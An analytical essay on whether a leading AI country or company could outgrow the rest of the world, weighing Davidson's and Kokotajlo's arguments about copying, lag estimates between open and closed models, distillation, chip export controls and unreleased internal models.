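In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). A country could then turn output into more labour, so its growth would keep accelerating. In a footnote, he gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead when both grow by 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger one stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings,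 so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the other.

Davidson considers several objections, including the gains from trade and supply chains that no country controls alone, and concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The objection he finds fairly convincing is that followers could copy. (Resources in space come into his essay separately, as something a leader could seize to make its lead permanent.)

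Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson says the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model in a similar way, by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. He adds that rivals can train on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

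A government that wanted to stop this would have to stop its own companies from selling. A company profits from each sale it makes, while the harm from foreigners learning how the product works falls on the whole country. Competing companies have little reason to hold back.

Davidson also expects much of the new technology to be made abroad, because AI can supply unlimited expertise but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use German machines to build better robots, which would then be in Germany from the start. He isn't sure who would keep the profits, since American companies might capture most of the gains or gradually buy up the factories. Germany could then have the new technology without its people controlling it, like Britain when the first farmers arrived.

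He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would do so, because it would mean giving up income in the short run and shutting out friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely scenario is that a group of countries led by the United States extends its current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort.

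A single company could coordinate more easily than a country, so copying would be less of a problem for it, but Davidson thinks a company is less likely to succeed because it would start with very few of the world's machines and factories. In his example, it has $1 trillion worth and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the rest of the world stood still, the company would pass that total after nine doublings. That would take nine months if its machines could double in number every month, and nine years at the one-year doubling time Davidson had estimated for the period just after AGI. He later added that a company might have far better AI than the first AGI by the time it started building, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

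### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already argued that copying would not keep pace with faster technological progress. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution while people still leaked and spied at roughly the usual speed, he argued, the leading project could stay months or years ahead. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo acknowledged that England had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project.

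He later acknowledged a flaw in this argument: a lead in ideas is different from a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that nobody else knows and its rivals find 100 new ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals find those 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas secret. That is hard if most of the ideas it uses are public, because those speed up its rivals too.

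When Davidson's essay appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, Kokotajlo cited his old post in the comments and added that once AI does the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job in the laboratory. He thinks it would be much easier to keep the AIs doing a company's research from leaking secrets than to keep an industry full of people from doing so.

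In the comments on the Forethought essay, Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he suspected that spies and hackers account for only a small part of copying, and that selling products and publishing results matter more. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. An imitator starts with clues, such as the finished product, and would also have AI to help.

Kokotajlo and Davidson then realised that they were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo was thinking of people without comparable AI, who might need months or years to understand a new product. By then the leader would have replaced it. Davidson was thinking of a follower whose AI was about six months behind the leader's, or who could buy access to the leader's AI from companies competing to sell it.

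Kokotajlo replied that a six-month lag could still be too much. Davidson worked out what that lag would mean in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. At the scenario's fastest point, six months would correspond to roughly a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which combines better software and more chips. That is 20 doublings, or one about every nine days. Davidson accepted that German companies with AI six months out of date might then be unable to catch up by taking products apart.

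He answered that software progress would eventually slow, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of robots and factories still had many years to run, followers would have time to catch up. The lag formula supports the software part of his argument. A six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64 when capability doubles every month but only 1.4 when it doubles every year, so the ratio can fall without the leader losing any technology.

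Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader turns its software advantage into an industrial lead before that advantage fades. Davidson agrees that this would work if the leader controlled more than half of the world's useful machines and factories within six months of the slowdown, but he doubts that machines and factories can multiply so quickly. He also points out that the leader would need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months and work with the follower instead.

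The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. If factories take a year to double, as Davidson had estimated, a six-month head start gives the leader about 40% more industrial capacity, and a fast follower has a reasonable chance. Kokotajlo's scenario needs factories that double every few weeks or months, and nobody has built factories that double nearly that fast.

The kind of secrecy Kokotajlo describes is also some way off. Anthropic reported that none of its research was fully autonomous in August 2026, so the people supervising the research still know how it works and can take that knowledge to another company.

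### How far behind are the followers now?

Most published estimates compare closed models, available only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Its previous estimate, also based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, was three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

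The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed on hacking tasks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture.

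yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and asks how long ago a closed model first reached the same score as each leading open one.

| Test | Period | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
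| AISI's hacking tasks | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | 2026 | about 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | June 2026 | 3.4 months |

These lags do not show a leader getting further ahead, measured in time. One has grown by a month and another has shrunk by two or three, although the tests are too different to average. But even if the lag stays at four months, the ratio between the leader and the follower can still widen if progress is speeding up. Test scores don't measure that ratio, so we can't tell from Epoch's eight-point gap how many times as much research the better model can do.

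Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a 16-point rise. At that rate, an eight-point lead would make a leader's staff about twice as productive as a follower's, which is a rough upper limit.

All these measures show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. When yaroslavvb collected the data, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Open models could take longer than 3.4 months to reach 60 if the frontier is accelerating and followers can't copy any faster.

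*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests understate the followers' lag by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that tests may overstate the lag, because some companies that host open models run them badly. If the true lag is eight months instead of four, the leader's advantage is squared. With capability doubling every three months, the leader would be 6.3 times as capable as the followers instead of 2.5 times.

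The gap between open and closed models also doesn't measure the leader's lead over its nearest rival. In the Epoch data, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 all score between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error. All four are closed. The leading company that spring probably had at least three others close behind it.

### Copying from outputs and controlling chips

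A developer can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and so copy some of that model's skills without knowing how they were produced. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation, but there is some indirect evidence in the Epoch data. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5.

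Ordinary software progress doesn't explain such a large saving. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 1.5 in that time. Distillation could account for some of the rest, since a follower that trains on another model's answers doesn't have to repeat the computation that went into making that model. So could published methods or better engineering at Moonshot. Some of the gap could also be error, since Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have prepared its model more carefully for public tests. The comparison is consistent with extensive copying but doesn't prove it.

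A company can limit distillation by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, selling access to fewer people, or hiding a model's intermediate reasoning so that rivals see only the finished answers. But as long as many people can use a model, a determined rival can probably collect some of its output.

Export controls on chips limit how many AI researchers a follower can run, but they don't stop ideas from spreading. Because ideas are nonrival, a follower could copy every discovery and still have a much smaller research workforce for lack of chips. Suppose the leader has five times as many chips, software efficiency doubles every six months, and the follower copies new software after four months. The leader's software is then 1.59 times as efficient as the follower's, so the leader can do about eight times as much AI research work (5 × 1.59 ≈ 7.9).

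On these assumptions, the chips matter far more than the secrets. Even if the follower could copy instantly, the leader's workforce would still be five times as large. But as long as copying stays quick, the follower can use most of what that workforce discovers. The follower is then in the same position as Belgium, which is why Davidson treats chip controls as only one part of the effort a leading country would need.

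Cheap open models partly offset a shortage of chips. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models AISI tested cost much less to run than the closed ones they matched. If they cost less because they need less computing power, a follower can run more copies on the same hardware.

### Leads that public releases may hide

Published lags are counted from the day a model is released. A company may have used that model internally for months before then, and it may have a better one that it has not released. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, while followers release theirs as soon as they finish, a public lag of four months means a true lag of seven. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is then 5.0 times as capable as its followers, not 2.5 times. Followers can also hold models back,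 so the true gap could be smaller than the public one.

The Epoch data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the company announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score, so outsiders cannot compare it with other systems. A system like this can help its owner's researchers without affecting any published estimate of the gap.

Withholding a model also slows copying, because rivals can't train on its answers and outside testers can't report what it does well. Companies can also withhold research findings to slow copying, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence in METR's assessment. The more of its progress a leader hides, the less reason there is to assume that the lags measured so far will continue.

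A leader that sells its best model earns money for more chips but gives followers something to copy. Keeping the model secret protects its lead, but the company then has to find the money elsewhere. Kokotajlo thinks that investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years, as Google's parent company did when DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. The leading developers now spend many times that amount, so they would find it much harder to go without customers.
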